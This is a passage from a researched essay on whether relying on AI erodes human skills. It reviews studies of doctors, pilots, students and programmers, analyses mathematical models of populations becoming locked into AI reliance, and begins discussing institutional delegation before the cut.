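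These trials can't show deskilling, because people don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. The people without AI had just done eleven or twelve fraction problems themselves, so they were better warmed up. Some of those who had used AI may also have been less willing to try. In the second trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% of those who had asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who wanted to finish quickly may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to skip problems, since skipping didn't reduce their pay.

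Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. If so, each shortcut could make the next one more tempting. But they tested everyone immediately and say they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, looking only at procedures done without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth,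 in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

That is six fewer patients in every hundred, and a missed adenoma can turn into cancer. But the study was not randomised. The two periods fell at different times of year, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. It measured how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

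| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 past procedures | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 past procedures | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.76 to 1.12 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that range. The two teams counted different growths, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in Norway.

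Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish decline may therefore be temporary. They cite an earlier finding that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when software is marking it. A doctor who has got into the habit of waiting for the marks could presumably drop it much faster than they could rebuild a lost skill.

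The Norwegian trial is less reassuring than it appears. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and might have improved more if they had never used AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase.

### Pilots and drivers

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with various systems switched off. The pilots could still fly well by hand, although many said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. The researchers suggested that pilots keep these mental skills if they actively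 follow the flight while the automation flies.

Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested the spatial memory of 50 drivers. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives did worse when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and the heaviest users had declined most. Thirteen is a very small sample. Drivers whose memory was already fading may also have turned to navigation for that reason, although heavy users had not rated their sense of direction as poor.

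Writers on AI often overstate these studies. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) treats the 38% of pilots who failed basic awareness tasks as a 38% loss of ability. But Casner's team tested each pilot only once, so nobody knows how the same pilots would have done earlier in their careers. The paper also turns a correlation from the drivers' results into a decline of roughly 30%, but a correlation can't show how much ability anyone lost.

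### Learning with AI

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 in maths lessons at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with textbooks and notes, one with a version much like ordinary ChatGPT, and one with a tutor version that withheld answers and gave hints written by teachers.

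Students with the ordinary version did 48% better than the textbook group on practice problems, then 17% worse on an exam without AI. Students with the tutor version did 127% better in practice and about the same as the textbook group on the exam. Holding back answers therefore prevented the harm but produced no extra learning, despite the much higher practice scores. The exam took place in the same session, so it did not measure how much any group would remember later.

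Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a trial at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They asked 52 working programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for programmers who had used the assistant and 67% for the others, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

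Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Programmers who handed it everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six such patterns, so each average comes from a handful of people, who chose their own approach. They also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged delegation. They gave the quiz straight afterwards, so the trial measures what people failed to learn in about half an hour.

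Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI then scored 63.5% on a test without it, compared with 56.3% for the other students. A week later, the gap had shrunk to 3.9 percentage points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the first gap may reflect cheating, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Excluding students who admitted breaking the rules cuts that gap almost in half, though nobody broke them in the second session.

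Contractor and Reyes' design held study time almost constant, which may explain much of the disagreement. Most students used the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI. Those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, a student who finishes early can do something else. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge this limit and don't claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

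Their results also depended on how students used the tool. The 9% of AI users who only had it do the work handed in essays that graders rated far above those of students without AI, but when they wrote alone a week later, they had no advantage. Because students chose how to use the tool, other differences between them could explain this result. However, Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments in which researchers randomly steered some learners towards using the same tool for help instead of answers. In four of the six, those learners did better on later tests, which makes it more likely that the way people use AI causes some of the difference.

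Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that Fan and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT to some of 117 participants, who wrote better essays but showed no detectable difference in what they had learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who could get cheap AI help with logic puzzles improved less than people with no AI, but the evidence was weak even by a lenient standard. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, a respectable effect for an educational intervention. However, many of those studies tested tools designed for teaching, so the average is weak evidence about students working alone with an ordinary chatbot to meet a deadline.

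### Two years of homework

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county over 30 months. In June 2025 they asked the students when they had first used AI, and about 80% reported having used it by then. The researchers compared how each of these students' marks changed after they first used AI with the marks of students who had never used it.

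After six months with AI, students' homework scores were 18% higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Losses in the high school and college entrance exams built up more slowly, reaching 24% and 18% respectively after about two years. If that is right, short trials miss much of the harm. The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who finished their homework implausibly fast and got high marks on it. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little.

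These effects are enormous. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* notes that the fall in monthly exam scores is more than four times as large as the gain from a leading AI tutoring programme in Nigeria. It also suggests another possible cause of the fall, since many parents in parts of China move away for work, and a child whose parents have just left might both turn to AI and do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues argue that their figures look inflated because averaging marks across subjects reduces the variation between students, and that the effect is about half as large by the more common measure. Even that would be very large. The two-year estimates also rely on the few students who were already using AI by mid-2023, who may have been unusual.

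A different kind of study, using American data, points to the same conclusion. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared maths students before and after ChatGPT appeared and found that they now spend less time on problems and learn less from them. FutureEd reports that students used to get about 80% of certain word problems right in supervised tests and now get about 60%. Their scores on graphing problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot, did not fall. Lost schooling during the pandemic should have lowered both scores, so AI is the more likely cause. However, the study compared different years and could not identify which students had used AI.

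In the Chinese data, the loss after five months of AI use fell from about 25% for students in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, so students or their teachers seem to be adapting. But the students in both countries mostly kept using AI, so neither study can show how quickly they would catch up if they stopped.

### How quickly does a lost skill come back?

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people lose half of an unused cognitive skill within weeks or months. At a half-life of three months, someone would keep a quarter of the skill after six months and a sixteenth after a year. Some skills last far longer, as the pilots' hand-flying shows. In a 1998 review of studies on skill decay, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found large average losses after a year without practice, with larger losses for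 mental tasks than for physical tasks.

People usually relearn faster than they first learned. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this on himself in the 1880s by memorising lists of meaningless syllables. A month later he could recall few of them, but he relearned the lists in about a fifth less time than they had first taken. The saving may well be larger for a working skill, which is much richer than a list of syllables. We don't yet have good measurements for skills that people have handed to AI, and they would be useful because relearning is a large part of the effort of going back to working without it. The speed of relearning also determines whether a whole population can go back in the model from *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026).

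In never-skilling, the person has no earlier learning to build on. A programmer who never understood Trio has to learn it from the beginning, and may not know what she is missing.

A loss can persist without being hard to reverse. André Barcaui (2025) tested how much Brazilian business students remembered 45 days after studying a topic with or without ChatGPT, and those who had used it scored 11 percentage points lower. The blog post *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026) explains that this result doesn't prove permanent harm, although some people online took it as proof. The students who used ChatGPT learned less at the start and were still behind six weeks later, but nobody had tried to teach them the material again.

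### When the tool disappears

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, which created an unplanned test. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where people share code. In a first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so some programmers probably recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT.

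Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones got less routine work done. The large early figure therefore deserves little weight. The ban also provides little evidence about lost skill, because ChatGPT had existed for only four months and everyone affected had recently worked without it. A similar ban today would be a much harder test of people's ability to work without AI.

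Service outages are shorter but can reveal more, if researchers know how long each person has used the tool. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined outages this way in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. When the software failed, agents who had used it for a while still resolved problems faster than they had before they started using it. They had apparently learned from the suggestions. Many of these drew on patterns in the best agents' replies, so newcomers could see how experts handled problems. Agents also still had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it.

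### Where would new experts come from?

Experienced people may gain more from AI tools than beginners do. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A senior lawyer can see why a suggested sentence is better than her own, which a junior lawyer may not yet be able to do. If this holds more widely, AI could make today's experts better and still leave fewer people able to replace them.

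Employers may also stop hiring beginners. Juniors have traditionally done routine work that offset the cost of training them, and if AI does that work for less, a firm has less reason to take them on. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see such a fall. Rising interest rates and technology firms' correction for a hiring spree during the pandemic may explain part of the decline, although the researchers tried to allow for shocks to individual firms. In a Danish study the same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours.

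Students respond to the job market too, and a fall in their numbers can be temporary. After the dot-com crash, the share of new American undergraduates who planned to study computing fell by more than 60% between 2000 and 2004. Jobs came back, and computing departments later had more students than before. But those departments still had their teachers, and employers still wanted beginners. If student numbers fell because AI was doing beginners' work, they might not recover in the same way.

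The problem is easy to miss because trainees take years to become experts. In a hypothetical profession with 1,000 specialists, 40 retire each year and are replaced by 40 who have finished five years of training. Employers stop taking trainees at the start of 2027. The number of specialists stays at 1,000 until the end of 2031, because people already in training keep qualifying, so employers see nothing wrong during the five years when action would help most. If they notice the shortage in 2032 and start hiring again at the old rate, the number will still fall to 800 by the end of 2036.

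Employers also need a way to tell which juniors can work without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks at elite programming contests, which ban AI in their qualifying rounds and finals, and argues that such tests reveal an ability that practice records can't. A firm that sees only AI-assisted work may promote people for years before learning whether they could do the job without help.

### Weeks and years

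The randomised trials described here tested people within minutes, a week or, in Barcaui's case, six weeks. Over such periods, there is good evidence that people who let AI do a task learn less from it, and some evidence that they give up sooner just afterwards. There is much less evidence that experienced people lose existing skills, and the results from the Norwegian doctors give reason to doubt that any such loss usually lasts long after people stop using AI. The Chinese exam results are a serious warning about the effects on students over years, but they come from a single county and lack a randomised comparison. The closest long-term evidence on experienced workers concerns autopilots and satellite navigation.

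Pedersen and colleagues' three-phase design is the right one for this question because it measures the same people before they use AI, while they use it and after they give it up. But none of their doctors used AI for more than a few hundred procedures, so someone would have to repeat the trial with people who have relied on AI for several years, and test them again after several months without it.

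## Can a whole population become stuck in reliance on AI?

Most people could probably relearn a skill that AI use has weakened, given time and a reason. A whole population may still never do so, because people decide partly by looking at how well others are doing, and someone who has just given up AI and hasn't yet relearned the skill makes working alone look like a bad choice. Several researchers built mathematical models of this problem in 2026. Nobody has yet observed a population giving up AI, so the models can show what would make it hard to go back, but not how hard it will be.

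### Copying whoever does better

Lambiotte models a large group of people who all do the same task, either alone or with AI. Someone who works alone earns s, their own skill, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone who works with AI earns b, however skilled they are. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI:

- Working alone: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)
- Using AI: ds/dt = −λs

Here λ is the speed at which skill changes. In Lambiotte's example, people reconsider how they work about once a week and their skill adapts over about five weeks, so λ is 0.2 per week. After five weeks, a complete beginner who practices has a skill of 0.63, and an expert who relies on AI has a skill of 0.37.

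When people reconsider, they look at one other person at random. If that person works differently, they copy them with probability

½ + (β/2) × (the other person's earnings − their own)

Lambiotte sets β, the weight people give to earnings, at 0.8. At that value, someone earning 0.5 who meets someone earning 1 will copy them 70% of the time. But people can't see what they would earn after switching. An AI user who copies an expert by giving up AI will earn only what their own remaining skill allows.

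### When experts adopt and when users return

Suppose everyone is an expert earning 1, and one person tries AI and earns b. If b is above 1, experts who notice this person are more likely to copy them than this person is to switch back, so AI use spreads. If b is below 1, AI use dies out.

Now suppose everyone has relied on AI for so long that their skill has gone, and one person gives it up. This holdout earns nothing at first. After t weeks of practice they have a skill of 1 − e^(−λt), so their example becomes more attractive the longer they last. But each week they may also meet an AI user who is doing better, and go back. Holdouts multiply only if each of them converts, on average, more than one AI user before giving up. Lambiotte shows that the average number of converts is

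[1 + β(s̄ − b)] / [1 + β(b − s̄)]

where s̄ is the holdout's skill averaged over the time they hold out. This is greater than 1 only if s̄ is greater than b. People therefore return only if AI pays less than a typical holdout earns, and a typical holdout is still a learner.

It is easy to calculate s̄ under weak selection, which means that earnings have almost no effect on whom people copy. A holdout meets an AI user every week and copies them half the time, so holding out lasts two weeks on average, while skill takes five weeks to adapt. Let ρ be the ratio of those two times, which is 2/5, or 0.4. The chance that a holdout lasts at least t weeks is e^(−t/2), and averaging their growing skill over that time gives

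s̄ = λ / (λ + ½) = ρ / (1 + ρ)

With ρ at 0.4, this is about 0.29, so people will stop relying on AI only if its payoff is less than 29% of an expert's. At β = 0.8 the threshold is higher, at 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts give up soonest and those who remain are more skilled than average. Lambiotte checked this by simulating 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users. The holdouts' chance of bringing AI use below half fell to zero as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

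If b is between 0.32 and 1, the population is bistable, meaning that it can stay all expert or all reliant under the same conditions, depending on its past. Suppose b rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and the population switches to AI. If b then falls back to 0.9, or even to 0.4, people keep using AI. This failure to return to the old state when the old conditions return is called hysteresis. If skills never faded, the thresholds for adopting and leaving AI would both be 1, and people would drop AI as soon as it benefited them less than expert work. Lost skill therefore makes it harder to leave AI, but not to adopt it.

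### Would patience be enough?

At b = 0.6, everyone in a reliant population earns 0.6 when they could earn 1. Each of them could stop relying on AI without the others, because what a person earns by working without AI doesn't depend on how many others do the same. The former bus riders, by contrast, were stuck because none of them could bring back the bus alone. A holdout who kept going would be earning more than the AI users in less than five weeks, and after about eleven weeks would have made up everything they lost while learning. The population stays stuck because people compare this week's earnings and never plan ahead.

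If real AI users were in this position, telling them how quickly the skill comes back might free many of them. But Lambiotte's holdouts have an easier time than real ones would, because they can learn without a teacher and no employer turns them away for being slow.

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a reason why a person might not persist even when nobody else stands in the way. In this model, people learn from the steps they do themselves and forget the steps they hand to a tool. They hand over more when the tool is easily available and when their own competence falls below a certain level, so losing skill leads to more reliance, which erodes the skill further. Someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent once the tool's availability passes about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a well-trained person keeps the skill until about 0.87. Making the tool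 scarcer again helps only once its availability falls much lower.

Past training protects people only if they can work out how the tool gets its answers, as they can with a map but not with satellite navigation. Krakauer concedes that the evidence for two stable states is indirect. Krakauer proposes testing for them directly by making a tool more available to a group of people, then less available, and checking whether their skill returns at the same level of availability at which it was lost.

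Patience wouldn't help in the situation Hila describes, because each person's reward there depends on what others do. Suppose two consultants can each check their AI's output or skip checking. They earn 3 each if both check and 2 each if neither does. If only one checks, the one who checks earns 1 and the other earns 4. Each earns 1 more by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and are worse off than if both had checked. These numbers are invented, but any numbers ranked in the same order make a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the TikTok users faced.

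Hila also changes Arthur's model of competing technologies so that the quality of AI-assisted work starts to fall once enough people delegate. This decline could eventually undo the lock-in, because errors would accumulate until clients stopped trusting the work.

### Four months of cheap AI

In the simplest version of Lambiotte's model, a population where everybody uses AI can never change, because there is nobody working without it to copy. Lambiotte therefore adds a 2% chance that someone who is reconsidering will pick a way of working at random, as a newcomer or a curious person might. There are then always a few people working the other way, which narrows the range of b in which both states are stable from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

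Lambiotte then simulated a temporary advantage. The population started with few AI users and a payoff from AI of b = 0.6. The payoff jumped to 1.2, as it might if suppliers cut their prices, and later returned to 0.6. When the jump lasted 15 weeks, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed reliant on AI. At 16 weeks 30% of them did, and at 17 weeks all of them were still reliant on it years later.

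The cut-off would be less sharp in a real population, whose members learn and switch at different speeds. It also depends on how much people experiment. If only 0.5% of decisions are random, AI use takes longer to build up and the jump has to last about 24 weeks. "Locked in" here means that more than half the population still used AI 400 weeks later. Given enough time, chance alone would move any finite population out of either state.

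A rapid fall in b can also delay the return. When b rose from 0.1 to 1.2 over about two years and later fell at the same speed, AI use rose above one half at b = 1.11 and fell back below it only at b = 0.19. When b rose and fell very slowly, these crossings happened at 0.86 and 0.45.

### Why relearning matters more than forgetting

People may forget a skill faster or slower than they relearn it, so Lambiotte also varied the two rates separately. The table shows the results when the relearning rate stays at 0.2 per week and the forgetting rate changes.

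| Speed of forgetting, compared with relearning | People return if b is below | Share of AI users that tips the rest into reliance, at b = 0.6 | Weeks of high payoff needed for lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 0.32 | 71% | 21 |
| Equally fast | 0.32 | 59% | 16 |
| Twice as fast | 0.32 | 48% | 13 |

Only the last column includes the 2% of random choices. The tipping shares apply when people's skills have had time to adjust to how they work.

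The threshold of return is the same in every row because holdouts in a fully reliant population start with no skill, however quickly they lost it. The threshold depends on how much they can relearn before they give up. Doubling the speed of relearning raises it from 0.32 to 0.49, so people would return to working alone even if AI's payoff were still almost half of an expert's. Forgetting matters earlier, while some people are still skilled. If people who have just stopped using AI have forgotten a lot, working alone looks worse to everyone, and fewer AI users are enough to tip the population into reliance.

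The outcome also depends on who has the remaining skill. Lambiotte compared populations in which 70% of people used AI, b was 0.6 and average skill was 0.6. Some went back to working alone and others ended up entirely reliant on AI. According to the boundary Lambiotte measured between these outcomes, a population goes back to working alone if 90% of its non-users and 47% of its AI users are experts and everyone else has no skill. If those shares are 30% and 73%, everyone ends up using AI, although average skill is the same. People judge working alone by those who do it, so experts who use AI don't make working alone more attractive until they stop using AI, and their skill fades in the meantime. Skill held by non-users had about three times as much influence on the outcome as the same amount held by AI users.

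A few people who still do the job well without AI may therefore do more to help a profession return to working without it than many who struggle. A profession that tracked only its average skill could miss the difference between these two groups.

### When everyone's work looks the same

Frigerio and colleagues published a closely related model a month before Lambiotte's. Their model includes crowding, the loss of value when many people's AI-assisted work looks alike. An advertising agency that uses AI may stand out if its rivals don't use it, but not if they all use the same AI models. If x is the share of people who use AI, each of them earns b − cx, where b is what a user would earn without crowding and c is the strength of crowding.

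As AI spreads, fading skills make working alone less attractive, but crowding also makes working with AI less attractive. The population can get stuck only if fading skills have the stronger effect. In Lambiotte's version without random choices, crowding adds c to the threshold of return. With c at 0.3, people would go back to working alone once b fell below 0.62 instead of 0.32. The threshold of adoption stays at 1, because the first person to use AI has no crowd to compete with.

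In Frigerio and colleagues' model, making AI output more diverse can make reliance on AI harder to reverse. They suppose that developers diversify the output enough to reduce crowding from 0.25 to 0.10. The payoff at which experts start adopting AI hardly moves, from 0.96 to 0.95, but the payoff at which users give it up drops from 0.79 to 0.65. Crowding is one of the main reasons to give up AI, especially when almost everyone uses it, and more diverse output weakens that reason. The researchers don't conclude that AI output should be uniform, since more original work may also be worth more to the people who read or buy it.

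They also find that a population can be divided without being stuck. Suppose that 40% of people use AI at any given time and average skill is 0.6. If people switch back and forth often, nearly everyone's skill is close to 0.6. If they stay with their choice for a long time, most are either experts or almost helpless without AI. The average gap in skill between people who are using AI and those who aren't is ρ/(1 + ρ), which is about 0.03 when ρ is 0.03 and 0.75 when ρ is 3.

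Divided populations are harder to lock into reliance on AI, since the people still working without it are good at doing so and worth copying. When Frigerio and colleagues treated everyone as having average skill, both states were stable for b between 0.33 and 0.92. When they tracked each person's skill and set ρ at about 1, the range shrank to 0.79–0.96. At a ρ of about 2.8, the range disappeared.

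Real values of ρ could be that high. Frigerio and colleagues estimate ρ as 0.69 times the period over which people's choices persist, divided by the half-life of an unused skill. For a skill with a half-life of three months and choices that persist for about a year, ρ is 2.8. The year is a guess, because nobody has measured how long people's choices about AI persist. If that guess is roughly right, a split between experts and dependent users is more likely than a whole population stuck in reliance.

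### When relearning needs some remaining skill

Park and colleagues reach a much darker conclusion, largely because they assume that people learn by building on what they can already do. With H for human capability and D for the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, their equation is

dH/dt = L(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − F × H × D

where L and F are the speeds of learning and forgetting. The small number ε, which they set at 0.01, stands for what education can teach someone who has no capability left. In Lambiotte's model a person with no skill learns fastest. Here the same person learns about 25 times more slowly than someone who has kept half of their skill.

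In this model, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when others are delegating. Almost any AI outperforms someone with no capability, so complete reliance is stable however poor the AI is. In Lambiotte's model, by contrast, people go back to working alone if the AI is bad enough.

The better assumption depends on the skill. Someone who never learned algebra can't make much progress by practising calculus, and a profession with no experts left has nobody to teach beginners. But neither model accounts for the head start people usually have when relearning a skill.

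Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, but their equation doesn't support this. They say that going from no capability to half capability after AI is gone would take about 2,000 time units, yet elsewhere they put recovery at 77.8 units. Solving the equation with their settings gives about 92. They seem to have reached 2,000 by assuming that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, although it speeds up as skill returns. Recovery is still slower than the loss, since full reliance would destroy half of someone's capability in about 23 units. But if one unit is a month, recovery would take less than eight years.

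Park and colleagues' best-known number is a threshold at K = 0.85, where K = 1 means that AI matches a fully capable human. They report that human capability collapses abruptly as AI passes this threshold. But in their equations, a fully capable population that delegates nothing remains stable until K reaches 1. The 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people with random variation, whose capability started at about 0.8. An AI with K above 0.8 was better than the typical person from the start, which probably explains much of why the collapse happens near 0.85. They found thresholds between 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied other settings, but they did not vary the starting capability in those tests.

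Park and colleagues also estimate K for real AI models by dividing the models' scores on exams and coding tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. But passing a bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job. The threshold also depends on where people start, so it can't be used to predict when a collapse would happen. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that comes from their model.

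Their main test uses PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. They fitted the model to 102 maths scores from 15 countries and report that it accounts for 94.6% of the variation with only three parameters. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because they used each country's internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and almost all the scores, which run from 2003 to 2022, predate ChatGPT. Three shared parameters also can't explain why Finland started far above Indonesia, so the model presumably takes each country's starting score as given. Much of the 94.6% would then reflect lasting differences between countries.

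A separate straight line for each country fits the scores better, at 98.1%. Park and colleagues still prefer their model because its value on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters is 521, against 541 for the straight lines (lower is better). Adding a penalty for 15 starting scores would raise their model's value to about 590 and reverse the result. We could learn little about lock-in even from a perfect fit, because no country in the data gave up the internet and then tried to recover.

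### What the models assume

All of these models treat skill loss as a consequence of using AI. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), for example, more AI help lowers skill in the long run and sometimes lowers productivity, but the model assumes that help and effort are perfect substitutes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews surveys in which heavier AI users tend to score lower on critical thinking, but like the one-off tests of pilots, these surveys can't prove a decline.

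Earlier tools didn't always weaken skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that students who used calculators became better at calculation and problem solving. But a calculator does only one part of a maths problem, and these students still had lessons. It is uncertain whether an AI assistant that can do the whole problem will have the same effect.

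Lambiotte's main model also assumes that an expert and a novice do equally well with AI. If skill improves AI-assisted work too, AI becomes less attractive as people's skills fade, and lock-in is harder to sustain. In Lambiotte's test with mild crowding and some random choice, the range of b in which both states were stable narrowed from 0.24 when skill made no difference to AI-assisted work to 0.05 when full expertise added 0.4 to it. Lock-in is therefore less likely for tasks where users need to know the subject to ask good questions or spot errors.

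Because the model includes only one skill, it may overstate the loss. A translator who lets AI write first drafts may get better at editing or at dealing with clients. Park and colleagues tried a version with two skills, in which people used the time they saved on one to practise the other. Total capability rose slightly while AI was good at only one of the skills, but people lost both once AI was good at both.

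Lambiotte acknowledges that none of the model's parameters comes from data on real AI users. The model is useful for identifying what to measure, but its figure of 0.32 shouldn't be treated as a forecast for any profession. The gap between the two thresholds is a more robust result, since it also appears under several other rules for how people copy one another.

### If AI stays better than experts

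Being stuck is harmful only when b is below 1. If AI keeps improving, b may stay above 1 for many tasks. A fully reliant population then earns more than a population of experts would, and nobody wants to go back. The lost skill matters only if AI fails, is withdrawn, or stops being trustworthy.

Suppose b is 1.2. A person with no skill earns nothing while AI is down, but unless it is down more than a sixth of the time, they still earn more on average than an expert working alone. Few services are that unreliable. But the average is a poor guide for work that can't wait. If every hospital's AI fails on the same night, better diagnoses during the rest of the year won't help that night's patients.

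If AI disappeared for good, everyone would have to relearn, and the speed of relearning would matter as much as it did for the threshold of return. At Lambiotte's speed, each person would lose about five weeks of expert earnings. An advantage of 0.2 of an expert's weekly earnings makes up for that loss in 25 weeks, so people who had used AI for more than half a year would still come out ahead. But if skill took ten years to adapt instead of five weeks, a person who had lost all of it would lose ten years of expert earnings, and would need to have used AI for fifty years to make up for it.

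A moderate decline in AI could do more lasting damage than a complete withdrawal. If b fell to zero, people would have to work alone, and in Lambiotte's model they would become experts again. If b fell from 1.2 to 0.6, they would keep using AI and earn 40% less than experts, perhaps for years. To recover, they would also have to notice the decline. Everyone in the model can see what everyone else earns, but in practice, people who can no longer check an AI's advice on whether a bridge is safe may keep trusting it after it gets worse.

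Employers can plan for such failures. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI is better than its workers but sometimes fails. Involving workers more lowers today's output but keeps them able to step in. The firm can be most willing to do this when AI is moderately reliable, because workers have little to stay ready for if it never fails, and a system that fails often is hardly worth using. In Park and colleagues' simulations, people also kept more of their capability when AI was sometimes unavailable. With K at 0.9, they ended up with a capability of 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time and 0.13 if it never failed.

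Planning ahead doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps the skill. Singh and colleagues cite work by Caosun and Aral in which a decision-maker who foresees the loss of skill can still rationally choose to use AI. Firms that plan ahead may also protect the wrong workers. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn. When workers can move to other employers, firms use practice to attract good workers, and may give the most practice to people who are already almost as good as the AI. Beginners, who would one day have to replace those people, could then get the least.

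## Can institutions take back decisions they have delegated to AI?

An organisation can lose an ability that its members still have. Every official in a benefits office may know how to judge a claim, but if the office has only enough staff to judge a hundred claims a week, it can't take over from an AI system that judges ten thousand a week.

Delegation on that scale still seems uncommon. Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Much of this use is probably for help with drafting or searching, which leaves the decision with a person. The companies that build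 AI have delegated more than others, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

### How delegation becomes hard to withdraw

Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 claims a day, and each of its 200 claims handlers can settle ten a day. It lets an AI system settle the claims instead. While the insurer still employs the handlers, it could switch back overnight.

An insurer that lets AI decide claims may find it hard to return to human review once its rivals adopt similar systems and start paying claims within the hour. Its customers would have to wait days for a payment they could get elsewhere the same day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) expects firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that give it up, and expects similar pressure between states. The economic argument is reasonable, but the paper offers little data on how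 strong the pressure is.

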